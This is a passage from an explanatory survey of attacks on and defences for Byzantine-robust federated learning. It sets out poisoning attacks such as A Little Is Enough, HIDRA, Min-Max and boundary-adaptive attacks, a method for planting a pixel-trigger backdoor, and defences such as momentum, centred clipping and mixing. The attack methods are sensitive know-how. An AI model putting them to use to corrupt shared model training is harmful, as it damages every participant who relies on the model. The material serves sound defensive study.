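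s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker then takes the largest z for which φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, s is 26 − 24 = 2. The limit is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, divides by the number of honest workers instead, so the limit becomes 24/26 and z about 1.43. That version is more exact, since only the honest values follow the normal distribution.

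Krum has a different weakness. If the attackers all send the same update, with each of the d parameters shifted by one standard deviation σ, its squared distance from an honest update is about 2dσ², half from the shift and half from the honest update's own noise. Two honest updates are also about 2dσ² apart, so the false update is no more remote than an honest one. It gets a better score because its distance to the other attackers' identical copies is zero.

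For CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues made 20% of the workers Byzantine and set z to 1. Without an attack, the model was 59.6% accurate. The losses in the table must be percentages of that figure rather than percentage points, because Krum's loss is greater than 59.6. The last column is calculated from these losses.

| Rule | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |
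| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Average | 28% | about 43% |

The plain average did best because it dilutes the false updates. If 20% of the workers shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Krum adopts a single update, so whenever it picks a false one, the model takes the full shift. In a separate test without a defence, Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's values by one standard deviation, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 20.9%. Krum's result is almost the same, which suggests that it chose a false update in nearly every round. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first stage discards honest updates and can keep all the false ones, which roughly doubles the false updates' share.

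Averaging is still not a solution, because one worker can ruin the average by sending a huge vector. Baruch and colleagues suggested that an attacker unsure of the server's rule could have one worker send such a vector and use the rest for the subtle attack.

Their choice of z is harder to justify than their results. The MNIST experiment had 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, for which s is 14 and the formula gives a z of only about 0.6, but they used 1.5. They say they started from the 24-of-50 example, where the limit is 1.75, and chose 1.5 to leave a margin for errors in estimating μ and σ. They had a better argument for Bulyan, whose second stage receives only 27 of the 51 updates. If 12 of those are Byzantine, the formula allows a z of about 1.45. No similar argument covers the trimmed mean, so the false values there were probably not the median. The attack evidently works anyway, because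 a dozen values on the same side still shift the result.

The damage depended on the task. When every worker's gradients were shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, accuracy was still 77.8% on MNIST but fell to 17.5% on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues explained that on an easy task, honest workers' gradients soon become similar, which leaves little spread for an attacker to exploit. The main defence against the attack was momentum, a running average of each worker's gradients, because it reduces their noise and therefore their spread.

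### The same trick plants a backdoor

Preventing convergence gains an attacker little, Baruch and colleagues pointed out, since the server notices and can respond by blocking some of the workers. They therefore used the same range to hide a backdoor. The attacker trains its own copy of the model to minimise

α · (loss on the backdoor examples) + (1 − α) · (distance from the honest parameters),

where the distance counts each parameter's change in units of zσ. It then trims any parameter that has moved more than zσ from the honest mean and has all its workers send the result.

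In the main experiment, the trigger was a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in the upper left corner, and the attacker wanted the model to label any image with that square as class 0. Again, 12 of the 51 workers were Byzantine, but z and α were both only 0.2.

| Rule | Clean accuracy, MNIST | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate, MNIST | Attack success rate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | – | – |
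| Average | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

On MNIST, models trained with each of the three robust rules lost less than one point of clean accuracy and learned the backdoor almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the loss was four to eight points, which a server could miss if it had no earlier model for comparison. A simpler backdoor, meant to make the model mislabel one particular training image, worked more than 95% of the time.

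The attacker had tuned the updates to evade the other defences, which is the only reason averaging again looks like the best one. With z = 1 and α = 0.5 on MNIST, averaging learned the backdoor perfectly and kept 95.6% accuracy on clean images, higher than the robust rules.

### Turning the step around

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) examined the direction of the server's output. Training makes progress only if the output points broadly the same way as the true gradient, so that their inner product is positive. A rule that keeps its output within a fixed distance of the true gradient does not ensure this, because the gradient shrinks as training succeeds. Once the gradient is shorter than that distance, the output can point the opposite way and still be within the bound.

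In this attack, every Byzantine worker sends −ε times the average of the honest updates, for some positive ε. The best ε depends on the rule, and against the coordinate-wise median it should be large. For example, if three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their average is 0.1. With ε = 20, two Byzantine workers each send −2, and the median of all five values is −0.1. The server has chosen an honest value, but it steps the wrong way because that value has the opposite sign to the honest average.

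For Krum, ε should be small. In another of their examples, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. Each false value has two identical copies and two honest values nearby, which gives it a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1, although the honest average is about 0.22.

Xie and colleagues proved that the median can fail in this way when there is one fewer Byzantine worker than honest workers. If all the false values lie on one side of the honest ones, the median is the honest value closest to them. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, this reverses the expected step for any noise distribution once the gradient in every parameter is below about 0.29σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is normal, the smallest of the 13 honest values is on average 1.67σ below the mean,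 so the attack can succeed much earlier in training, when gradients are larger.

Their theorem for Krum is more demanding, requiring more than 20 honest workers at ε = 1 and more than 884 at ε = 0.1. In practice, the attack needed far fewer. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25 workers and began the attack after it had made some progress. With 11 Byzantine workers, Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but withstood the attack at ε = 10. With 12, the median failed at ε = 0.1 and 10. Training stalled even at ε = 0, when the Byzantine workers sent only zeros.

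These results explain why earlier tests looked reassuring. Krum's designers had also tried reversed gradients, but the ones they used were very long, and those are the easiest for Krum to reject. In the label-flipping test of the median, the false values probably fell on both sides of the honest ones and so largely cancelled out.

Xie and colleagues concluded that Byzantine tolerance needed a new definition based on the inner product. Such a condition was missing for the median, but Krum's definition already included one, and the attack succeeds where the noise is too high for Krum's proof to apply. Their experiments gave the attacker 44% or 48% of the workers, close to the maximum, whereas Baruch and colleagues had cut Krum's accuracy by a third with 5%.

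### Searching for the worst update a rule will accept

Both attacks use a formula fixed in advance. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead treated each round as an optimisation problem. Let w be the model the server would produce without an attack, w′ the model it produces with one, and s a list of +1s and −1s showing whether each parameter would have risen or fallen. The attacker chooses its updates to maximise

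sᵀ(w − w′),

the total distance by which the attack pushes the parameters against their intended direction.

For Krum, the attacker starts from the last global model and moves every parameter against s by the same amount, λ. It begins with an upper bound on λ and halves it until a simulated Krum selects the false model. The other Byzantine workers send nearly identical models to make that selection more likely.

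For the trimmed mean, the best attack is simpler. If a parameter is about to rise, the attacker sends values just below the lowest honest one, and if it is about to fall, the attacker sends values just above the highest. Among the seven workers, two values of 0.85 lower the trimmed mean to 0.97, as two values of −10 did, but are much harder to notice.

Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 workers, 20 of them compromised, and moderately heterogeneous data. The table shows the share of MNIST digits that a neural network misclassified.

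| Rule | No attack | Random false updates | Attacker sees only its own workers | Attacker sees all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Krum again did worst, and attacks on it were almost as effective when the attacker didn't know the honest workers' updates. On tissue images from cancer patients, the trimmed mean's error also rose from 17% to 69%. The known error bounds for the median and trimmed mean still held because they describe only how error scales and leave out constant factors. As Fang and colleagues observed, an error 100 times larger can satisfy the same bound.

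They left Bulyan out of their main experiments because it runs Krum many times per round and does not scale, but they found that the attack on Krum also works against Bulyan. They also tried a defence in which the server drops models that raise the loss on its own test examples. This defence stopped the attack tailored to the trimmed mean but not the one tailored to Krum.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, generalised this approach. The attacker picks a harmful direction, such as the opposite of the honest average, and searches for the largest step in that direction that will escape rejection. If it knows the server's rule, it can test candidates against a simulation. If not, it can use one of two general limits:

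- *Min-Max* keeps the false update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest ones.
- *Min-Sum* keeps the sum of its squared distances from the honest updates within the largest such sum for any honest one.

The honest values in the seven-worker example are at most 0.3 apart, so attackers using Min-Max can go as low as 0.9, the value that defeated Krum. With Min-Sum, they can go as low as 0.88. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reported that these attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones.

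All these attackers coordinate within a round, but they may choose a different direction in the next. In *PoisonedFL*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argued that much of the damage therefore cancels out over time. They designed an attack that keeps the same direction throughout training and needs no knowledge of the honest clients.

### Looking for the direction the attackers share

Coordination also makes the attack easier to detect when parameters are examined together. A shift of one standard deviation is undetectable in any single parameter, but it adds up when many workers make the same shift across a million parameters. If ten of 51 workers do this and the honest noise is independent between parameters, the variance of the updates along the direction of the shift is about eight times the largest variance that honest noise alone produces in any direction.

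Spectral defences look for such a direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's version, divide-and-conquer (DnC), works on a random sample of the parameters to keep the computation manageable. The server subtracts the average from each update, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and scores each update by how far it lies along that direction. It discards the highest scorers, repeats the process on other random samples, and averages only the updates it never discarded. In their experiments, DnC was 2.5 to 12 times more resilient than earlier rules.

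Statisticians had developed a related method, filtering, with a stronger guarantee. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, call a rule weak if its worst error grows as √(d · f/n), as for the median and trimmed mean, and strong if it grows as √(f/n), without the factor √d. Filtering is strong, and it repeats three steps:

1. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and measures the variance along it.
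2. If the variance is below a threshold, usually between 4.5 and 9 times the normal variance of honest updates, the server returns the average.
3. Otherwise, it lowers the weight of updates that lie far out in that direction and starts again.

Suppose the attackers control 20% of the updates and want to move the average by b. They must place their updates 5b away from the honest mean, which adds 4b² to the variance. With the lower threshold, b cannot exceed about one standard deviation of the honest updates along their noisiest direction. This limit applies to the whole vector, whereas the trimmed mean allows a similar error in every parameter separately.

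The first step requires a lot of computation. The usual exact method takes a number of operations proportional to d³, where d is the number of parameters, and needs about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. Practical versions therefore split each update into chunks of about 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately.

Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HIDRA, that exploits this shortcut. In each chunk, the attackers all send the same values, which point away from the honest average but lie close enough to it to keep the variance just below the threshold, so the filter removes nothing. Because the errors in different chunks are at right angles, the total error grows with the square root of the number of chunks, and therefore again with √d. A CIFAR-10 model with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 chunks, so the total error is about 41 times the error in one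 chunk.

They tested this with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and IID data. Under filtering, MNIST accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 62%, while earlier attacks reduced accuracy by less than 5%. When the attackers saw only their own clients' updates, the loss was almost as large on MNIST, at 86%, but only 26% on CIFAR-10.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is fundamental, because for some inputs a fast strong rule would also provide a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance. Yet they cite approximate methods whose running time grows as n²d. With 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters, that is about 17 billion operations per pass, compared with 5 × 10¹⁸ for d³. Filtering whole updates therefore looks feasible when there are few clients, and it would remove the chunks that HIDRA exploits. The remaining error would still depend on the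 honest updates' largest variance, which can grow with the size of the model. HIDRA is also not stealthy, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a defence designed for it could recognise its signature.

Other attackers can avoid standing out in any direction. *SpectralKrum* (2025), which proposes another spectral defence, notes that such filters fail if false updates vary only along directions in which the honest ones differ. Even simple label flipping may produce such updates.

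### Attacks on the edge of acceptance

A more recent attack targets the boundary between accepted and suspicious updates. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) sorts defences by how they treat an update beyond that boundary. A hard boundary excludes the update, as in Multi-Krum, Bulyan and DnC. A soft boundary reduces its influence smoothly, and a semi-soft one reduces the weight of updates with certain suspicious features. The attacker takes the last global update as the centre, picks a starting update near the presumed edge and flips the signs of some of its coordinates.

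Zhao and colleagues simulated federated learning on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, and the server sampled 10% of them each round. In their threat model, the attacker can control any share of the clients below half. The table gives test error on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would have an error of 90%.

| Defence | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Boundary-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 68% | 52% | 90% |
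| Multi-Krum | 83% | 90% | 46% |
| Median | 74% | 11% | 84% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 72% | 90% |
| Bulyan | 64% | 85% | 90% |
| DnC | 49% | 23% | 85% |
| FLAME | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| RoseAgg | 39% | 32% | 20% |

The new attack reduced model accuracy to the level of random guessing, or close to it, under five of these eight defences, including DnC, which had been fairly effective against Min-Max. However, it was weaker than both older attacks against Multi-Krum. FLAME and RoseAgg, two later defences built against backdoors and colluding clients, were much more effective against the new attack.

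On MNIST, *A Little Is Enough* left the error below 7% under every defence. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weakness of older attacks to sampling, since the server rarely selects any given malicious client. But sampling does not change the attackers' average share of the clients selected in a round, and the same attack did great damage on CIFAR-10 with the same sampling. A more likely reason is that honest clients agree closely on an easy task, as Baruch and colleagues had noted.

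No defence withstood every attack in the comparison. FedPerturb, a 2023 attack that alters only some of the parameters, raised FLAME's error on CIFAR-10 to 77%. It had almost no effect on RoseAgg on CIFAR-10, but raised RoseAgg's error to 49% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

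## What do momentum and differing data do to the guarantees?

The attacks that defeated the early rules hide in the noise of honest gradients and push the model in the same direction every round. Momentum averages gradients over rounds, which removes much of that noise and makes the attacks harder to hide. However, when clients hold different data, their honest updates also differ because of the data, and averaging over time does not remove those differences.

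### Why the server needs a memory

Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all ignore information from earlier rounds. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that no such rule can converge fully, however long training runs.

A small example shows why. Suppose 100 workers train a model with one parameter, and up to 20 may be Byzantine. In every round, about ten workers send the value 10 and the others send 0. Two explanations fit:

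- All the workers are honest. One mini-batch in ten happens to contain unusual examples with a gradient of 10, so the true gradient is 1.
- Twenty workers are Byzantine. The honest workers always send 0, which is the true gradient, and the Byzantine ones take turns sending 10.

A server that ignores which worker sent each number receives the same mixture in both cases. Its output is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, and more rounds add no evidence. A server that keeps a running average for each worker can tell the cases apart, because all 100 averages settle near 1 in the first case, while in the second 80 stay at 0 and 20 settle near 5.

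The theorem applies even to a bowl-shaped loss. If a share δ of the workers is Byzantine, the noise in a gradient has variance σ², and μ measures how steeply the bowl curves, the final loss exceeds the best possible loss by an amount of order

δσ² / μ.

Larger mini-batches reduce σ², but the error never reaches zero.

Memory helps only if the same workers stay Byzantine. Chen, Su and Xu let the attacker control different machines in different rounds, and Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the limit applies to every algorithm against such an attacker, with or without memory. They suggest registering the participants in advance. Even then, a server that trains on phones may have little history for each one. If it samples 200 of 500,000 clients per round, as in the largest federated averaging experiment, each client returns about once in 2,500 rounds. Momentum therefore suits data centres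 and small groups of institutions much better than phones.

### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, each honest worker i sends a running average mᵢ instead of its latest gradient gᵢ:

mᵢ ← β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ.

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade from the worker's average. At β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. The noise in an honest worker's gradients is independent from one round to the next, so averaging cancels most of it and reduces its standard deviation to about 23% of the original. Averaging does not shrink a bias that a Byzantine worker repeats every round.

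In the seven-worker example, the honest values had an average of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.114. The false value of 0.9 that defeated Krum was 1.2 standard deviations below that average. With momentum at β = 0.9, the honest standard deviation drops to about 0.026, which puts the false value more than five standard deviations away. Attackers who know about the momentum will send something closer, such as 1.01, so momentum mainly reduces the harm they can do unnoticed, to about a quarter.

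The workers have to do this averaging themselves. If the server applied momentum after combining the updates, it would average the noise in its past combined updates, along with any bias they already contained.

Momentum also has a cost, because old gradients describe an old model. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, analysed the trade-off. As β rises, the honest workers' momentums draw closer together, but their average lags further behind the current gradient. The lag matters less when the model changes slowly, so they tie β to the learning rate γ:

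β = √(1 − 24γL),

where L measures how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move. A smaller learning rate allows a larger β.

Their theorem covers any rule whose output differs from the average of the honest workers' vectors by at most a fixed multiple of the greatest distance between two of those vectors. They showed that the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum all qualify whenever fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. With such a rule, the expected squared length of the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so training approaches a point where the loss is flat. The proof assumes only a smooth loss and noise of bounded variance, and unlike Krum's original proof, it holds even when the noise outweighs the gradient.

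Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. With β = 0.99, the qualifying rules came close to the accuracy of training without attackers under all four attacks, including *A Little Is Enough*. Without momentum, that attack did serious damage. A rule that fell outside the theorem did equally badly with and without momentum.

### Centred clipping

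Karimireddy and colleagues paired momentum with a new rule, centred clipping, which limits how far each worker can pull the result away from a reference point v:

v ← v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖).

The server proceeds as follows:

1. It sets v to the previous round's result.
2. It subtracts v from each worker's vector.
3. It scales down any difference longer than the limit τ to exactly that length.
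4. It averages the differences and adds the average to v.

The server can repeat steps 2 to 4, but one pass is often enough and takes about as much computation as the coordinate-wise median.

Suppose the seven workers again send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and two values of −10, with v = 1 and τ = 0.2. None of the honest differences from v exceeds 0.2, so they stay unchanged. Clipping shrinks each false difference from −11 to −0.2. The seven differences now add up to −0.2, and adding their average to v gives about 0.97. The result depends on the starting v, since from v = 0 the server would clip all seven differences and reach only about 0.09 in one pass.

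The proof covers up to 10% Byzantine workers, and at 10% it bounds the error at about 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. That is too loose to be useful in practice, although Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to improve the constants. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping did best under almost every attack. Clipping without momentum still lost considerable accuracy under the *A Little Is Enough* attack.

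Farhadkhani and colleagues objected that setting τ requires knowledge of the noise, which the server normally lacks, and that the proof for centred clipping allows far fewer attackers than theirs. Their tests also suggest that settings chosen for one attack can expose the model to another. Raising β to 0.99 protected centred clipping against *A Little Is Enough* but made it much worse against simple label flipping, while β = 0.9 could work well.

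### One number for each rule

By this stage, papers on robust aggregation used several definitions of robustness, which made the rules hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the robustness coefficient, κ, which compares a rule's squared error with the spread of the honest updates. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

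‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S),

where x̄ is the average of the updates in S. The inequality has to hold for every such set because the server does not know which one is honest.

When the two Byzantine workers in the seven-worker example sent 0.9, Krum's squared error was 1.9 times the variance of the honest values, while the trimmed mean's was 0.5 times. These ratios are for one attack, whereas κ has to cover the worst case. The plain average has no finite κ.

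No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). To see why, suppose five of the seven workers send 0 and two send 1.

- If the five workers sending 0 are the honest ones, they agree exactly, their variance is zero, and the rule must return 0.
- If the two workers sending 1 are honest and two of the others are Byzantine, the honest values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.4 and their variance is 0.24.

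The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 in the second case too. Its squared error is 0.16, which is f/(n − 2f) = 2/3 of the variance.

Allouah and colleagues found that the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit as long as the Byzantine share is not close to one half. Krum and the two medians do not, because their κ stays at about 1 or more even when very few workers are Byzantine. The same analysis removed the number of parameters from the coefficients of the coordinate-wise rules. Those rules are still weak in large models because κ multiplies the total variance over all parameters, which grows with the model. For example, a κ of 1 permits a shift of one standard deviation in every parameter.

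A rule with a κ of 5 also satisfies the definition with 6 or 7. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore defined κ* as the smallest value that works, which is the worst ratio of squared error to variance over all possible inputs. They used it to give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after its introduction. The proof covers the fast variant, which computes the scores only once, though with one more neighbour counted in each score than in 2017. If the server averages m updates,

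κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · min( (√2 + 1)², ( √((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m )² ).

The first term in the minimum gives the bound for Krum, which is Multi-Krum with m = 1. When few workers are Byzantine, Multi-Krum's bound is lower than Krum's only when m exceeds about 17% of n, and it is lowest at m = n − f. The table shows the bounds for 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine.

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
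|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

The ranges for Krum and Multi-Krum overlap, so these figures alone do not prove that Multi-Krum is better here, but they do prove that it cannot reach the universal minimum. Bareilles and colleagues built an example in which f honest updates lie at −1, f Byzantine ones lie just below 1, and the rest are at 0. Multi-Krum discards the honest updates at −1 and keeps the Byzantine ones because they are slightly closer to 0. The error is twice that of the five-and-two example, so the squared error is four times as large. The upper bound is also loose when there are few Byzantine workers. It approaches 1 as their number falls to zero, although Multi-Krum with m = n is then just the average and has no error.

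### Honest clients that look like attackers

The example of five 0s and two 1s also shows the problem with heterogeneity. Suppose the seven workers are hospitals, and the two sending 1 treat a rare disease the others never see. If all the hospitals are honest, the model should learn from those two. But a server that must tolerate two Byzantine workers cannot distinguish them from a pair of attackers, so every robust rule must return 0 and ignore the rare disease.

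Momentum does not help, because the hospitals' patients differ from one another in every round. The two specialists stand out as persistently as attackers would, and more rounds only give the server stronger evidence that they differ from the other hospitals.

Rules that use the middle of the gradients can fail in this way even without an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues first saw this with IID data, on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Their workers computed each gradient from a single image, so most gradients in each round came from the two most common digits. Models trained with Krum or either median learned only those two digits and reached only about 75% accuracy. Larger mini-batches fix this when every worker draws from the same data, since each batch then contains a mixture of digits.

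They do not fix it when each client holds only some of the digits. In a companion paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) split an unbalanced MNIST by digit among 20 honest clients. They also designed an attack for balanced data, called mimic, in which every Byzantine client copies the updates of one honest client. No server can filter out the copies, because each is identical to an honest update, but together they make that client's data look far more common than they are. They tested mimic with five Byzantine clients out of 25.

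| Rule | Unbalanced data, no attackers | The same, with bucketing | Mimic attack | The same, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The plain average beat Krum and both medians in every column. Centred clipping did nearly as well as the average, because it shortens an unusual update instead of discarding it. The table also gives the results with bucketing, the proposed remedy for the other rules.

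### Mixing the updates first

Bucketing makes the updates more alike before a robust rule sees them:

1. The server shuffles the n updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates each and averages the updates in every bucket.
3. It applies Krum, a median or another rule to the bucket averages.

This resembles the batches in the geometric median of means, but the server draws new buckets in every round, so a client with rare data is averaged with different clients each time and its examples have some influence over time. As with those batches, averaging reduces the variance, here by a factor of s, but one Byzantine update corrupts its whole bucket. With 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, pairs make 13 buckets, at most five of them bad. Groups of three make only nine buckets, so five bad ones would be a majority. Karimireddy and colleagues found that pairs were usually enough.

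Allouah and colleagues objected to the shuffling, since an unlucky draw can leave the rule with poor buckets. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance:

1. For each update, the server finds the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of those n − f.
3. It applies a robust rule to the n averages.

Suppose five honest clients send 0, 1, 3, 4 and 9, which average 3.4. The client that sends 9 has unusual data, and two Byzantine clients copy it by also sending 9. The median of all seven values is 4, and Krum picks 1 or 3. With mixing, the server replaces each of the four smaller values with the average of 0, 1, 3, 4 and one 9, which is 3.4. Each of the three 9s becomes 6.8. Krum and the median now both return 3.4, the exact honest average, which includes one 9 and leaves out the two copies. The match is exact only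 because of the numbers chosen for this example. Bucketing would be unsafe here, since two attackers could corrupt two of the four buckets.

If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing gives it a new coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

This shrinks in proportion to f/n, as the lower limit does, so Allouah and colleagues call the result optimal. But because of the factor of 8, mixing doesn't always improve the bound. With one Byzantine worker in 100, it lowers the bound for Krum from 5.9 to 0.56, but with ten it raises the bound slightly, from 6.6 to 6.7.

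The experiments support mixing more strongly. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and gave the workers very different proportions of each digit. The table shows each defence's accuracy under the most harmful of five attacks. Averaging without attackers reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
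| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Every rule had its highest worst-case accuracy with mixing, while bucketing lowered the geometric median's. But even the best combination lost 19 points on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. The figures also overstate performance in practice, because each is the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, and whoever runs a real server under attack would not know when to stop.

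### What no defence can fix

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Let G² be a limit on how much honest clients disagree, measured as the average squared distance between their gradients and the average honest gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with a share δ of Byzantine clients, no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient below the order of

δ · G².

At a true optimum the gradient would be zero. Unlike the limit on servers without memory, this limit comes from differences between clients, which G² measures. Momentum and larger mini-batches reduce the noise within each client's gradients, but these differences remain even when every client computes its gradient exactly.

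Allouah and colleagues' matching guarantee is that the squared length of the gradient falls to at most 4κG², plus a term that shrinks toward zero with more rounds. With ten Byzantine clients among 100, even a rule with the lowest possible κ guarantees only that the gradient's length falls to about 0.7G or less. Training might do better than this bound.

Heterogeneity also lowers the breakdown point, the share of Byzantine clients at which a defence can no longer guarantee anything. This share is one half when clients have identical data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) cites a later result by Allouah and co-authors in which the breakdown point is well below one half when data differ.

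In an example with seven clients, three have no data that bear on a certain parameter, so they always send 0 for it. Two others pull the parameter towards +c, and the remaining two pull it towards −c. One of these pairs is Byzantine, but the server cannot tell which because the situation is symmetrical. Whatever value it chooses is at least c away from the right one in one of the two cases, and c can be as large as the attackers like. No rule can therefore limit the error, even though only 29% of the clients are Byzantine. The attackers only need to match the number of honest clients that have relevant data.

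More generally, if the honest clients' disagreement can be up to B² times the squared length of their average gradient, the same construction works once the Byzantine share reaches 1/(2 + B²). In the example, B² is 1.5, so the threshold is 2/7. The guarantees for any Byzantine share below one half avoid this problem by assuming that one fixed G holds for every possible model. That assumption fails when two honest clients' losses curve differently, because their gradients grow further apart as the model moves away from the optimum.

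A defender therefore needs to consider how many honest clients hold each kind of data, as well as the total number of clients. A group of 100 with ten attackers may be safe for common data but defenceless for data that only eight honest clients hold, and this weakness also makes backdoors hidden in rare data possible. Checking who joins helps because it reduces the Byzantine share, and so does recruiting several clients with each kind of rare data. Running more rounds or recruiting more clients of the same kind does not help.

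A larger model may also help. If it can fit every honest client's data at once, their gradients all approach zero together and the disagreement disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then converge fully, but only if B² is less than 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant for the aggregation rule. They had earlier proved a value of c = 4,000 for centred clipping. With that value and 10% Byzantine clients, B² would have to be below 1/24,000, so the honest clients' gradients would have to agree almost perfectly. The theorem explains why larger models might be safer, but it cannot guarantee that a real model is safe.

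Researchers in distributed computing instead set geometric conditions on the output, without assumptions about how the data vary. The classical condition, convex validity, requires the output to be a weighted average of honest vectors, with no negative weights. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, explain that this is possible only if fewer than one client in d + 1 is Byzantine, where d is the number of parameters. A model with a million parameters would need more than a million clients to tolerate one attacker. They propose a looser condition, that the output lie within a constant multiple of the radius of the smallest ball containing all the honest updates. An honest majority is then sufficient, and their best rule keeps the multiple below √2. But the ball grows as clients' data become more different, so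 this guarantee also weakens.

### Calibrated attacks and learned weights

Most attacks in these comparisons were developed for IID data, which may make the defences look better than they are. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a 2025 workshop paper, recalibrated existing attacks for clients whose data differ and tested them on standard datasets divided in several ways. It concluded that heterogeneity gives attackers more leeway to poison the model, and that current tests may create a false sense of security.

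A newer defence tries to learn how much each client should count. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, argue that treating all the remaining clients equally after removing suspects is a mistake, since the removal can leave some labels underrepresented. Their server therefore chooses the model θ and the clients' weights w₁, …, wₙ together, so as to minimise

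w₁f₁(θ) + … + wₙfₙ(θ),

where fᵢ is the loss on client i's data. The weights add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and at most s may be above zero. Each round takes two exchanges:

1. The clients send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
2. The clients report their losses and gradients on the trial model.
3. The server adjusts the weights to lower the total loss, keeps the s largest, and enforces the cap.
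4. It updates the real model with the new weights.

In a test on MNIST with very uneven data, where 40% of clients were malicious and sent reversed gradients, the honest clients' weights soon settled at useful levels while the malicious clients' weights stayed low. Parsa and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed earlier defences, especially when clients' data differed greatly and there were many attackers. They also proved a bound on its error that holds if no false gradient is longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server can approximate by clipping gradients.

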